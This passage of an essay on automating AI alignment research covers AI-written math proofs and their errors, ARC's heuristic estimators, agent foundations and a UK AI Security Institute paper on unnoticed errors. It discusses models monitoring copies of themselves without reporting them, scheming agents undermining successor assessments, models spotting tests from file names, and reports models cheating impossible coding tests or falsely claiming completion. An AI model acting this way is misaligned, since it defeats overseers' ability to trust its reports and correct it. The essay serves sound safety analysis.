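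Experts have looked more closely at a few results. OpenAI announced ten in August and said in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that AI generated the arguments while company staff helped prepare the manuscripts and Lean proofs. One result concerned soficity, the question of whether every group (a structure that describes symmetries) can be approximated by finite ones. Andreas Thom, who had co-written an important earlier paper on the subject, called the solution "creative and at the same time elementary". Francesco Fournier-Facio, another mathematician, told Scientific American that two recent papers by people had already brought the solution closer, which OpenAI's press release failed to mention. The AI's contribution was not necessarily small, but the model was finishing work that people had well under way.

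The manuscripts are also hard to use. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the manuscripts as AI garbage, though Hector Pasten, in Chile, noticed that the ones he read cited other people's work better.

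Bloom had the same difficulty with Astra's answer to the 1931 question. The proof constructs a sequence of matrices with the right properties, and Bloom understood it only after restating it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural. He and Adamczewski write that mathematicians have not yet properly "digested" the proofs, although the Lean check leaves little doubt that they are correct.

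### Convincing but false proofs

Before checkers were part of the process, a model's wrong proofs were a burden mainly because people had to read them. In September 2025 Moran Feldman and Amin Karbasi published a "Gödel Test", in which GPT-5 attempted five simple unsolved conjectures about optimization. They gave the model one or two background papers for each problem but did not tell it their conjecture. Its solutions to the three easiest were nearly correct, and for one of these it found a valid answer that refuted their conjecture. It failed on a problem that required combining results from two papers. On the last, it proposed the algorithm they had in mind but could not analyse it correctly. The faulty arguments could look plausible at first, so finding the errors took careful reading.

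A month later OpenAI staff claimed that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports Bloom's correction that the model had found existing papers he had missed. Finding forgotten proofs is useful, but it is weak evidence that a model can produce new ones.

Newer models solve much harder problems but still make mistakes. In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on a challenge of ten research problems and conceded in *Our First Proof submissions* that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. The challenge's organisers later tested four AI systems, and at least one system passed on seven of ten new problems. Thirty referees assessed the 39 submissions, with two or three reading each one, and the organisers will have to repeat that effort for every new system.

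In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, faster than people could referee them. It withdrew three a day later because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reported that OpenAI also revised 14 more to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. These 17 manuscripts are about 2 per cent of the total, but the true share with errors is probably higher, since few experts had had time to read many of the 722.

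It is unclear who caught the mistakes. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI found the mistakes in an internal audit. If Fakti is right, OpenAI could have found them before publishing.

The same weakness does less harm when a checker verifies the proofs. In Epoch AI's benchmark run, 66 of Astra's attempts used up their budget without producing a verified proof. Some may have contained convincing nonsense, but nobody had to read them to know they had failed. Theorists who can state their questions in Lean can therefore have AI make thousands of attempts and read only the ones that succeed.

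### The Center's central idea

As a backup to today's methods, the Alignment Research Center wants to predict an AI's behaviour by analysing its inner workings, instead of relying only on tests. Tests can miss behaviour that occurs on one input in a billion, or that a model avoids when it detects signs of testing.

Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out the mathematical problem in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). For example, a program might read 20 coin flips and sound an alarm only if two checks both pass. The first check passes if flips 1 to 10 are all heads, which happens one time in 1,024, and the second passes equally often. With no reason to think the checks are connected, the sensible estimate is the product of their probabilities, or about one alarm in a million runs.

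Suppose somebody reads the program and notices that the second check covers flips 6 to 15. Whenever the first check passes, five of those flips are already heads. The alarm therefore needs only 15 heads, which happens once in 32,768 runs, so the estimate rises 32-fold. Running the program on 10,000 random inputs would probably trigger no alarm with or without this overlap, so a tester could not detect the difference that way.

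The first estimate was a default that a good argument could overturn, not a proof. Mathematicians reason this way when they estimate how many pairs of primes differ by two, though nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs. Christiano, Neyman and Xu asked whether there is a general procedure, which they called a heuristic estimator, that takes a calculation and any arguments about its hidden connections and returns a reasonable estimate. It must accept good arguments without being swayed by misleading ones. They listed properties that such a procedure should have, found that no existing candidate had them all, and left its existence as their main open problem.

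In an AI model, the alarm would be some catastrophic action and the checks would be the billions of small calculations that lead to it. A good estimator could give the probability of the action without waiting for it to happen. It might also help developers notice when a model behaves well for an unusual reason. If an explanation accounts for the model's good behaviour during training but not its apparently good behaviour today, developers have reason to be suspicious.

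In late 2025 Neyman described a narrower goal that the Center had come to focus on. The Center wants methods that use a network's structure to estimate its average output, and that are at least as accurate as running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computing. This goal is easier to work on than the general question because it gives researchers something to measure.

### Which parts are mathematics and which are judgement

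Much of this program is the kind of work that AI did well in 2026. An AI could try to prove that a proposed estimator has one of the listed properties, or look for a calculation on which it fails. It could also design an estimation method for a particular type of small network and prove a limit on its error. For small networks, these methods can be scored, because enough random runs will closely approximate the true average. Agents like Anthropic's could compete to estimate that average most accurately with the least computing, although someone would have to watch for methods that exploit quirks of the chosen networks.

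The Center can't score an estimator on the very rare events where it most needs to. If a catastrophic action occurs on one in a trillion inputs, nobody can run the network often enough to measure its probability. Researchers would have to trust the estimator based on theorems about it or its accuracy on less rare events. No proof can settle whether that trust is justified for a trained network unlike the ones in the theorems.

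Before any proof, someone must also decide which properties an estimator ought to have, what counts as an explanation, and whether a network's average output on random inputs has much to do with how dangerous the network is. A wrong choice leads to correct theorems that don't protect anybody. This part of the work resembles the theory of agency, which has far fewer theorems to rely on.

Even in ordinary mathematics, finding the right statement is often the hardest step. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to work out what the key intermediate results should say than to prove them. They stress that their benchmark measures only problem-solving. There are some signs that AI can also pose problems. Infobae reports that several mathematicians told Scientific American they doubted a person had thought of some of the questions in OpenAI's October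 release, because the questions were so specific or so contrary to expert belief. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. Even if a model can ask good questions about number theory, it has no obvious way to learn which questions about neural networks matter for safety.

AI can help theorists choose definitions indirectly, by showing sooner that a definition is bad. A theorist may spend months on a definition before discovering that it has an absurd consequence. If an AI can find that consequence overnight, the theorist can try many more definitions in a year. This is a realistic use, because two of Astra's five results were disproofs, including one of a conjecture that people had worked on for most of a century.

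### How much of the program could speed up

Christiano said in the first of his 2026 lectures that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a meaningful risk even in the next six to twelve months. He put the chance at roughly even if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can, and stressed that any such number is a subjective opinion.

Wiblin's outline of the lectures gives no date by which the Center might finish. The remedies it lists are transparency, shared safety standards, international coordination and slowing down, so Christiano does not seem to be counting on his own group's theory to be ready in time. He says that AI has already automated mathematics, so he probably expects it to help with the Center's theorems, though that is an inference.

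The work that the Center's program requires is also unknown, because its main question may have no answer. The simple model can still show what AI's help might be worth. Suppose people would spend 40 per cent of their time on proofs and algorithms, 40 per cent on choosing definitions and questions, and 20 per cent on checking and understanding results. Suppose also that half of the time spent on choosing goes on finding out that a definition doesn't work, and that AI does whatever it can do 20 times as fast. These shares are guesses. For a program that needs 20 years, with a two-year window and a median arrival date eight years away, the formula for partial automation gives:

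| What AI speeds up | Share of the work (a) | Speed-up of the whole program | Chance of finishing in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 18% |
| Proofs and algorithms | 0.4 | 1.6 | 20% |
| Also tests of definitions | 0.6 | 2.3 | 22% |
| Also checking and understanding | 0.8 | 4.2 | 31% |

The second or third row seems most plausible at present. Lean can check a proof, but the reaction to OpenAI's manuscripts suggests that understanding one still takes people a long time. Developers may not need all of that understanding. They could use an estimation algorithm with a verified guarantee without following every step of its proof, just as engineers use theorems they have never proved. They would still need to understand what the guarantee covers.

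The table may be too pessimistic about the window. AI can already prove hard theorems but can't yet do most other research, so the window for this part of the program may already be open. If AI speeds up only the proofs and algorithms, but does so from now until transformative AI arrives, the chance of finishing rises to 34 per cent. That is higher than in the last row of the table and requires no progress on the conceptual part. It does require access to a good enough model, and the model behind the October results was still unreleased in late November.

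On Christiano's timeline the prospects are much worse. If transformative AI arrives in three years, a two-year window gives between 4 and 9 years of work, depending on the row, and an open window with help only on proofs gives about 5. The Center could finish by then only if it needs far less than 20 years of work. AI might also help by showing that the goal is impossible. From a verified proof that no estimator can have all the properties on the list, the Center would learn which of them to give up, perhaps years before people working alone would find out.

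## Agent foundations and research whose results are hard to check

The Alignment Research Center can have AI work on its theorems while people choose the definitions. Agent foundations researchers can delegate much less, because they are still looking for the definitions their theorems would be about. They hope to learn what no AI system can do, and later to design systems that stay safe even when they reflect on themselves, according to a survey of the field quoted in the 2026 discussion thread *ai for agent foundations etc*.

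### An agent playing against its copy

Suppose two copies of the same AI program must each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and they can't communicate. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The copies have the same information, and nothing in them is random, so they will make the same choice.

The program might reason that its choice can't affect the copy on the other computer. Whatever the copy does, defecting earns more (5 points instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so the program defects. The copy reasons the same way, and each gets 1 point. Or the program might reason that the copy will make the same choice it does. Then the only possible results are 3 points each or 1 point each, so it should cooperate.

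To choose between these arguments, we need to know what would have happened if the program had chosen differently. But the program's code fixes its choice, so this is like asking what else would be true if 7 + 5 were 13. Ordinary logic doesn't help, because anything follows from a contradiction. Researchers have proposed several theories of how to answer such questions, but none is generally accepted.

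It is easy to run an experiment in which programs play the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. Programs that cooperate will score 3 and programs that defect will score 1. This shows which program earns more when it meets itself, but the dispute is about whether that makes its choice rational. A defender of defection can accept the scores and reply that the cooperators were lucky in their partners, since each of them would have scored 5 by defecting while its copy cooperated. Philosophers have argued about a close relative of this puzzle, Newcomb's problem, since 1969, and they still disagree.

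Proofs also don't settle whether a rational program should cooperate with its copy. Somebody can prove that it cooperates by defining "what would have happened" so that the copy's choice changes along with the program's, or prove that it defects by defining the copy's choice as fixed, and the proof checker Lean would accept both proofs.

The puzzle is harder if the second program is similar to the first but not identical. Suppose it makes the same choice with probability p, and the first program treats its own choice as evidence about the second's. Cooperating then earns 3p points on average and defecting earns p + 5(1 − p), so the first program should cooperate if p is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. But two models trained on the same data might agree on 90 per cent of past questions and still disagree on this one, perhaps because only one of them produces the argument for defecting. There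 is no agreed way to decide which past choices are relevant to estimating p.

This question matters in practice because developers may assign one copy of a model to monitor another. If the copies expect to act alike, the monitor might overlook bad behaviour without the two ever exchanging a message.

Proof is more useful in the related problem of an AI building its own successor. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it wants its successor to follow the same rule using the same logic. To approve the successor, the AI must accept that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. Löb's theorem (1955) rules this out, because a consistent system of this kind can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. The AI can approve only a successor with a weaker logic, and that successor can approve only one with a still weaker logic.

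Today's AI might well find an obstacle like this and verify it in Lean, but it is much less clear what to do about it. Perhaps an AI should trust its successor because the successor is probably reliable, or because it has a good record, which is roughly how people trust one another, but no theorem can establish which kind of trust is good enough.

### Which concepts are natural

In agent foundations, John Wentworth studies why some ways of summarising the world are better than others. He hopes people will one day look through an AI's concepts, find one that describes a good goal, and make the AI pursue it. This will work only if people can recognise the AI's concepts.

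In *The Plan*, Wentworth (2025) explains the idea with a box of gas. The molecules collide constantly, and each collision multiplies any error in an observer's knowledge of their motion. After a short time the observer can predict nothing about the gas except what follows from its energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. This is true for a person, an alien or a superintelligence, so all of them have reason to describe the gas with the same few numbers. Wentworth wants a general theory of when a summary is natural in this sense.

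His main tool so far is what he calls a natural latent, which is roughly information that meets two conditions. First, many separate parts of a system each reveal it, as many small regions of the gas reveal roughly the same energy. Second, it accounts for all the correlation between the parts, so someone who knows it learns nothing more about one part by looking at another.

Wentworth can check whether the mathematics fits ordinary physical systems, a source of feedback that the copies puzzle lacks. But people can disagree about the fit. One reader of his update objected that the theory lumps together very different things, such as a particular solid object and the general concept of a tree, and that Wentworth had gone straight from a few examples to a general theory. No measurement can show whether an object and a concept belong in the same category.

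Wentworth asks why engineers and scientists so often draw complicated systems as boxes joined by lines, and wonders whether this reflects something general about the world. Another reader thought it instead reflects the limits of human minds, which can't follow many interacting causes at once. For example, nobody draws a diagram of why methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C, because the diagram would have too many arrows for anyone to understand.

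Experiments could help resolve this second dispute. Wentworth suggests training different neural networks on images or video and looking for similarities in how they represent the world. If networks quite unlike human brains also divide systems into a few connected parts, the reader's explanation will look weaker. An AI could run many such experiments, but somebody must still decide what would count as the same division in two networks.

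Wentworth acknowledges that he and his colleagues need another basic result to build on and don't yet know what it will look like. This makes their work very hard to hand to an AI, because they would have to ask it for the right question, whereas Anthropic's agents had a score to raise and Astra had a statement to prove.

### Why checking is the difficulty

Both problems are conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense. People have a poor record of judging such work, so their judgments are unreliable both for training an AI and for deciding whether to trust it afterwards.

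Carlsmith argues that experiments and proofs help settle disputes, and he points to sciences that have less of one or the other and find disputes harder to settle. Neuroscientists have limited access to the living brain, economists often can't run controlled experiments, and theoretical physicists sometimes argue about ideas that make no testable predictions. The comparison is informal, since brains and economies may just be harder to understand, but it fits the history of Newcomb's problem well.

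Carlsmith doesn't count Einstein's theory of relativity as conceptual research in this sense, even though it changed people's basic concepts, because it made predictions that astronomers could test. He suspects that conceptual progress with no testable consequences may matter less for building safe AI. That may be true of some debates in agent foundations, but it seems less true of the copies puzzle, because AI systems that reason differently about their copies will act differently, and people will have to decide which behaviour they want.

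An AI's conceptual work is also harder to trust than a colleague's. When people read a philosopher's paper, they usually have some reason to think the philosopher was trying to get the answer right, but they may have no such reason when an AI wrote the paper. Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so some of them would consider an AI "at the level of top human experts" excellent and others would consider it mediocre. A developer that trains an AI on the verdicts of one school of decision theorists will probably get an AI that agrees with that school.

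One critic thought Carlsmith had drawn the line in the wrong place, because experimental science also depends on conceptual judgement. The critic had found two estimates of how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical signals, about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating the experiments would only have confirmed both numbers. The critic attributed the difference to one group's mistaken assumption about what it was measuring. Carlsmith replied that proposing this explanation takes conceptual thought, but that experiments could probably test it once it had been proposed.

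This is a good reply, but the critic then pointed to a difficulty it doesn't remove. People can usually check an AI's claim that a theory is missing some particular thing, but they can't check its claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith answered that developers have the same problem when they want AI to suggest improvements to AI systems, and that they have strong financial reasons to solve it. But a company that overlooks a better design loses some money and can adopt the design later, while people who rely on an incomplete theory of agency might not get a chance to correct it.

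### Using easier research to improve the checking

Carlsmith is still fairly hopeful. In his 2025 essay, he already found AI systems better at philosophy than most bright undergraduates, and useful for thinking through conceptual questions. He noted that philosophers don't have to wait for laboratory results, so an AI that could do conceptual research well might do it very quickly.

His main reason for hope is that researchers could automate empirical work first, then use many AI agents to test ways of judging work that people can't easily judge alone. For instance, they could divide a long argument into small claims and have other AIs look for faults in each. They could also train an AI on questions with known answers and study how it behaves on questions without known answers. Better interpretability might show whether an AI is trying to answer a question or to please the person who asked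 it. That would give researchers some of the evidence about an AI's motives that people have about their colleagues' motives.

Suppose a team wants to know whether a debate between two AIs helps a judge who isn't an expert. It can choose physics problems with known solutions, hide the solutions from the judges, and count how often the judges choose correctly with and without the debate. An AI agent could run thousands of such trials. The team would then have to assume that a method that works for physics also works for decision theory, where nobody can count correct answers. Carlsmith accepts that such experiments are harder in conceptual fields. He also doubts that these methods would let anybody judge anything. For example, a large team of average online workers probably couldn't evaluate a new paper in string theory, however finely the task was divided.

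The assumption is weakest for disputes like the one about copies. Able philosophers have heard the best arguments on both sides and still disagree, so a debate between AIs could easily leave the judges no closer to an answer. The approach should help more when a proposed theory has a hidden mistake that anyone would recognise once somebody pointed it out. Much of agent foundations consists of finding such mistakes.

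In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, Josh Clymer proposes training an AI by grading how it reaches its conclusions. Developers would grade it on whether it changes its mind when it should and notices important uncertainties. They would choose subjects on which the graders have no strong views, such as how student loan policy affects university enrolment, so that the AI couldn't score well by agreeing with the graders. Clymer expects an AI trained this way to reach better conclusions than its graders could. He admits this works only if the AI begins with roughly honest aims and keeps them as the tasks get harder.

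A reader objected that critics who call AI research "slop" mean that it is hard to tell from good work, with faults so subtle that finding them can take longer than doing the work from scratch. Clymer replied that a well-trained AI would find its own subtle faults at least as often as people do. That is possible, but an AI could learn excellent habits for weighing evidence in a subject with data, such as student loans, and have little use for them in a subject with almost no evidence.

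### Building a signal of progress

Cotton-Barratt, writing in November 2026, agrees that conceptual research is harder to automate than empirical research because it lacks a verifiable signal of progress, but he draws a different practical conclusion from Carlsmith's. He expects companies to automate empirical alignment research anyway, since it needs nearly the same skills as research on making AI more capable, so he sees little reason to speed it up. If a great deal of automated empirical research is coming, he thinks it becomes more urgent to decide what that research should measure, which he considers conceptual work and often the hardest part of empirical research.

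He suggests several ways to help AI with conceptual research:

- collect good examples of it for training;
- build software that gets more out of the models that already exist;
- find ways to learn more from the conceptual research people have already done;
- create benchmarks for it, or at least suggest ideas for benchmarks.

Cotton-Barratt calls this work "somewhat fraught" because it could also contribute to dangerous technologies, but thinks it is probably worth doing.

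Building the benchmark is difficult because it requires good conceptual judgement, but this is manageable for mistakes that experts have already recognised. Researchers could collect definitions that experts once found attractive and later rejected, and test whether an AI can say what is wrong with each. The best examples would be unpublished, since an AI might have read about the others. Agent foundations has many abandoned definitions, and its researchers could start such a collection now.

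A high score would show that the AI is good at finding faults, but a definition in which it found none could still be the wrong one. The benchmark also wouldn't help with a question like the copies puzzle, where experts disagree about whether something is a fault. To include such questions, the people writing the benchmark would have to choose the answers they agreed with, and an AI trained on it would learn their opinions.

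### Whether clients can judge the experts

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, Wentworth (2023) thinks that most plans for automated alignment research try to improve the AI when they should improve the people directing it. He compares supporters of these plans to the client in a comic video who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that this is impossible, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle. A better expert wouldn't help, because the client doesn't know enough to ask for something that makes sense.

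The same ignorance makes it hard to choose an expert. Managers with no taste can't recognise a good designer, and people who don't understand alignment can't tell whether they have trained an AI to think about it well or only to sound as if it does. They may never find out, and then they can't improve the AI in the usual way, by seeing what goes wrong and fixing it.

Wentworth gives an example of how this could happen. Somebody asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of its plan. A researcher examines the model's internals, finds that it is only predicting what text would usually follow such a question, and reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone. This reassures the researcher's boss, but neither of them notices that the answer was never a judgement about the plan. The example is dated, because developers now train models to do much more than continue a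 text, but he expected real mistakes to be subtler than this one.

Better software could prevent some mistakes. Pilots of one kind of aircraft used to retract the landing gear by accident because its lever looked just like the wing flap lever, until somebody attached a small rubber wheel to it. But the designer of such a safeguard has to know which mistakes people will make. Wentworth therefore advises anyone who hopes to hand alignment to AI to learn as much as possible about alignment's hardest problems, and he thinks even partial understanding helps. This fits his advice that theorists should learn to use AI researchers, since theorists would be unusually well-informed clients. It also supports Nesov's claim that people can direct AI only as well as they understand the research.

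One reply to the idea that outsourcing never works is that people routinely and successfully buy work they couldn't do themselves, because checking work is often easier than doing it. Another reader added that if checking were rarely easier, somebody who solved alignment would be unable to convince anybody else. These are good arguments, but they are weaker for agent foundations, where even experts have trouble checking one another's work.

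The second reader also thought the plan could go wrong even with an AI that explains itself well, because a reckless company might ask its own AI for advice, receive a reckless plan and follow it. The reader thought outsourcing might be useful to a company that moved one step at a time, considered each proposal at length, and had strong protection against deception.

Wentworth had changed his mind very little by the end of 2025. He expects that if transformative AI comes soon, people will need AI's help, but their own understanding will be the main limit on progress because they will have to tell real advances from slop. So he plans to keep working on the foundations until very late.

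### Work that must be done in order

In 2022 Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups in the field, gave a different reason to expect trouble. He was answering researchers who justified making AI more capable by saying their work helped alignment even more. He asked them to imagine that alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can split 900 of these into five-year pieces and work on them all at once. The other 100 consist of four 25-year tasks that extra people cannot shorten.

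If transformative AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If the researchers finish all 900 years of divisible work but bring the deadline two years closer, none of the four long tasks will be complete. Soares thought that the long tasks were the real obstacle and that, at best, only a few years would remain once an early form of general AI existed. Researchers who joined then would mostly add labour for divisible work, which was never short of it.

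Soares expected theory to be the part that has to be done in order. Researchers in a technical subject often build on concepts that are slightly wrong. Their students learn enough from this work to see the fault and are young enough to start again with better concepts. If alignment needs three rounds of this, he thought five years would almost certainly be too short, however large the field became.

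Soares was mainly considering more researchers, but AI could also supply faster ones. If an AI thinks 50 times as fast as a person, it can do 25 years of sequential thinking in six months. How long people have taken on a problem is also a poor guide to how much thinking it needs, as Astra's answer to the 1931 question showed.

AI might also shorten the wait for a new generation of researchers. Researchers can start a fresh copy of a model at any time, and it will have no career invested in the old concepts. But it will have learned them from the same books and papers as every other copy, so it may not see the subject as freshly as a young person would.

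The steps that must go at human speed are much harder to shorten. If transformative AI is eight years away and the window is two years long, people do six years of work on one of the 25-year tasks before the window opens, which leaves 19. Any human-speed steps in those 19 years of work must take less than two years in total, however fast the AI is.

It is uncertain which steps would need people. They would have to understand the finished theory well enough to rely on it, and they might also have to check each stage before the next one begins. Carlsmith argues that this checking need not delay the research, because the AI can keep working while people read its work and step in only when they find a problem. He also thinks people won't need to understand everything, since they won't be the ones who build a superintelligence.

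Suppose a theory has four stages, and each takes an AI one month to develop and people six months to check. If the AI waits for approval after every stage, the theory takes 28 months. If it works ahead and four separate groups check the stages, the last check ends after 10 months. Even if the first check shows that the first stage is wrong and everyone has to start again, the theory takes 17 months. But if one group must understand each stage before it can follow the next, the checking alone takes 24 months and the theory takes 25, so working ahead saves only three months.

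I expect conceptual research is closer to the last case, because a person who hasn't understood a new definition can't judge what follows from it. Soares's conclusion therefore seems too strong for the thinking but about right for the understanding. Carlsmith's answer is for people to trust AI to check AI, which still depends on whether anyone can tell when AI's conceptual judgement is good.

### What happened when researchers tried it

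There is little direct evidence about AI in agent foundations, and most of it is researchers' reports of their own experience. One researcher, replying in *ai for agent foundations etc* in March 2026, said that a colleague tried to give part of their work to a language model about once a day. The models were most useful as "Google Search Plus Plus", for finding known facts relevant to the problem. They often wrote useful code and occasionally completed a proof that was conceptually simple but technically dense. For anything new they were "almost always useless", producing sentences that sounded relevant but made no sense.

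This is one team's impression, and it predates Astra and the other models that solved open problems in mathematics later in the year. The team's judgment about proofs is probably out of date. Its judgment about new ideas may be too, but solving a problem someone else has stated is weak evidence that a model can find the right concept.

*Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (October 2026) is a more recent example. The post is about people or agents whose present and future selves work against one another. It extends an earlier model of self-sabotage to games with several stages by changing a standard test of a plan's stability, which checks whether a player could gain by departing from the plan just once. Its author credits AI with substantial help in developing the mathematics. The subject is close to the copies puzzle, so the post shows that AI can already contribute to this kind of theory.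 It doesn't show that AI made the work much faster, or that the new definitions are the right ones.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful test in a neighbouring field. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, they gave AI agents the main questions from two unpublished papers about AI. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary of the study. The people who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' results and firmly rejected both.

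The agents could do the engineering, but they were poor at judging what makes research good enough to publish, responding creatively to design faults, and giving up on approaches that weren't working. They also used their resources badly and drifted away from their instructions. A second model failed in the same ways. Two papers are a very small sample, and reviewers who have already answered a question themselves may be hard to please. But the agents could investigate these questions by experiment, and an agent that can't tell when to abandon a failing experiment will probably find it even harder to abandon a failing definition.

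If AI can search the literature, write code and prove theorems, it might do 30 per cent of a theorist's work, ten times as fast as the theorist would. The 30 per cent is a guess. By the formula for partial automation, the whole program would then go 1.4 times as fast. In the earlier example of a 20-year program, that raises the chance of finishing in time from 18 to 19 per cent. If AI also became good at finding faults in definitions, it might do 60 per cent of the work, and the chance would be 22 per cent.

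## The UK AI Security Institute's case that errors would go unnoticed

The simple model counts a program as successful once it has done W years of work. But the program's results could still be wrong at that point, even if they convince everyone who reads them. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that this could happen to automated alignment research even if no AI tries to sabotage it. All four were at the UK AI Security Institute when they published the paper in May 2026.

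Bowkis and colleagues concentrate on the possibility that automated alignment research looks convincing but contains serious mistakes that nobody notices, so developers release a dangerous AI believing it to be safe. The research could also fail because a scheming AI sabotages it. Or people and AI together could find no solution, but then they would at least know that they had failed.

In the simple model, AI's help raised a 20-year program's chance of finishing in time from 18 to 35 per cent. If a quarter of those extra successes are mistaken, about 13 of the 17 percentage points are real successes, and the other 4 are cases where developers rely on a wrong result. Without AI's help, they would have had no result and would have known it. A false result makes things much worse if the company would otherwise have held its AI back, but only a little worse if it would have gone ahead anyway.

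### One AI assessing the next

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan much like Leike's and Carlsmith's, in which each AI agent helps align a slightly more capable successor. Developers first confirm that the initial agent isn't scheming. People and the agent then produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the successor isn't scheming. If the estimate is high enough, developers deploy the successor, which helps assess the next agent. People hand over more of the work at each step.

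The assessment must show a low risk and be calibrated, meaning the stated risk is about right. If developers state a 1 per cent risk for each of a hundred agents, roughly one should be scheming.

Small risks add up along the chain. If each assessment has a 2 per cent chance of clearing an agent that is in fact scheming, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one gets through in ten generations. A single scheming agent might be enough to undermine later assessments, because it would help to assess its own successor.

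Early on, people do most of the work behind the assessment. They choose what to measure, decide how far each result applies outside the experiment, and weigh the evidence as a whole. Later, agents invent the metrics and write the assessments, and people act more like a research funder that awards grants and reviews the results. A flaw in an agent's metric would then affect every study that used it.

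### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Leike calls a research task crisp if it has a clear standard of success and experts reliably agree on whether somebody has met it. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp. A fuzzy task has no clear standard, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though it is hard to write down exactly what makes something look like one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, which they call hard to supervise.

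Anyone who writes an overall safety assessment has to do such tasks. Because researchers can't put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, they test its honesty in harmless settings, look at its internals, or experiment on weaker models. They then judge how much the results show about the real case. They must also combine many results into one probability and decide which lines of research are worth pursuing.

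Metric-driven research also includes fuzzy tasks. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour must choose which behaviour to look for, what situations to invent, and how to interpret an ambiguous conversation. Agents can therefore raise a score, as they did in Anthropic's experiments, while people remain unsure how much the score means.

### Why developers can't wait for mistakes to appear

Scientists have often been wrong about questions of this kind. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, though they had little evidence for it. Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity forced them to give up the idea. Physicists recovered from such mistakes because they kept testing their ideas. Psychologists have been worse at correcting their mistakes because their ideas are harder to test.

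Alignment researchers may not get the same chance, because developers who trust an overoptimistic assessment may deploy a misaligned AI before anybody finds the error. Griffin (2026) says in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that alignment researchers lack safe feedback from outcomes, which would let them try something, see what happens and adjust. Griffin thinks this could make alignment research harder to automate than capabilities research, in which case k would fall behind c in the shrinking-window formula. Automating other sciences might teach people how to judge AI's work, but Carlsmith warns in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that this may happen too late.

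Optimists reply that developers can adjust their safeguards as they go, because new models improve in small steps. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Leike saying that "we can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models". Bowkis and colleagues agree that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models' intentions tend to appear in their written reasoning or their actions are obviously deceptive. But they doubt that methods tested on such models will work on models more capable than people. Small steps help only if a fault appears while the model is still too weak to do much damage, and nobody knows whether the worst faults will appear that early.

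### Why AI's mistakes may be harder to find

People also make mistakes that their colleagues miss, so the argument depends on AI's mistakes being harder to catch. The most convincing reason to think they are is that developers train AI partly on human approval. Suppose an AI makes 100 mistakes and reviewers would catch 80 of them. If training removes only those 80, the reviewers will find nothing wrong and may trust the AI completely, although 20 mistakes remain. Training could even add mistakes that reviewers miss, if those make the work look better. Human researchers also want to please reviewers, but they don't go through a training process that adjusts their brains to make them better at it.

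An AI may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers won't think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that puts the words "scheming test" in the file name of a test for scheming. The model taking the test could read the name and realise it was being tested. Models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from very slight clues, so an agent's writing style might also reveal a test, and a human reviewer would see nothing unusual.

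AI will probably produce far more research than people can read carefully. More papers will contain more mistakes in total, and hurried reviewers will catch a smaller share of them. This reason to expect unnoticed errors seems weaker than the others, because cheap AI labour can also repeat experiments and look for faults, which scientists seldom have time to do for one another. Volume is therefore a serious problem mainly for mistakes that AI checkers also miss.

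Finally, methods for aligning a superintelligence may depend on arguments that people can't follow. An AI might use new concepts, or rules of thumb that it learned from more data than anyone could read. Mathematicians were in a similar position with some of the AI-written proofs of 2026. Lean had checked many of those proofs, but no comparable program can check an argument that an AI is safe.

Some evidence suggests that current models make work look better than it is. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. Bowkis and colleagues concede that many such errors are relatively easy to catch at present, so the prediction that people will miss later ones is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

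### Ten papers that share an assumption

AI-written papers may also share errors. Copies of one model have the same training, and the researchers who use them share habits and assumptions. Pfau, who co-wrote the institute's paper, argues in *Scalable oversight at Resolution* that science is trustworthy more because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another than because individuals have good judgement. If one model or a few closely related ones do the research, much of this protection is lost.

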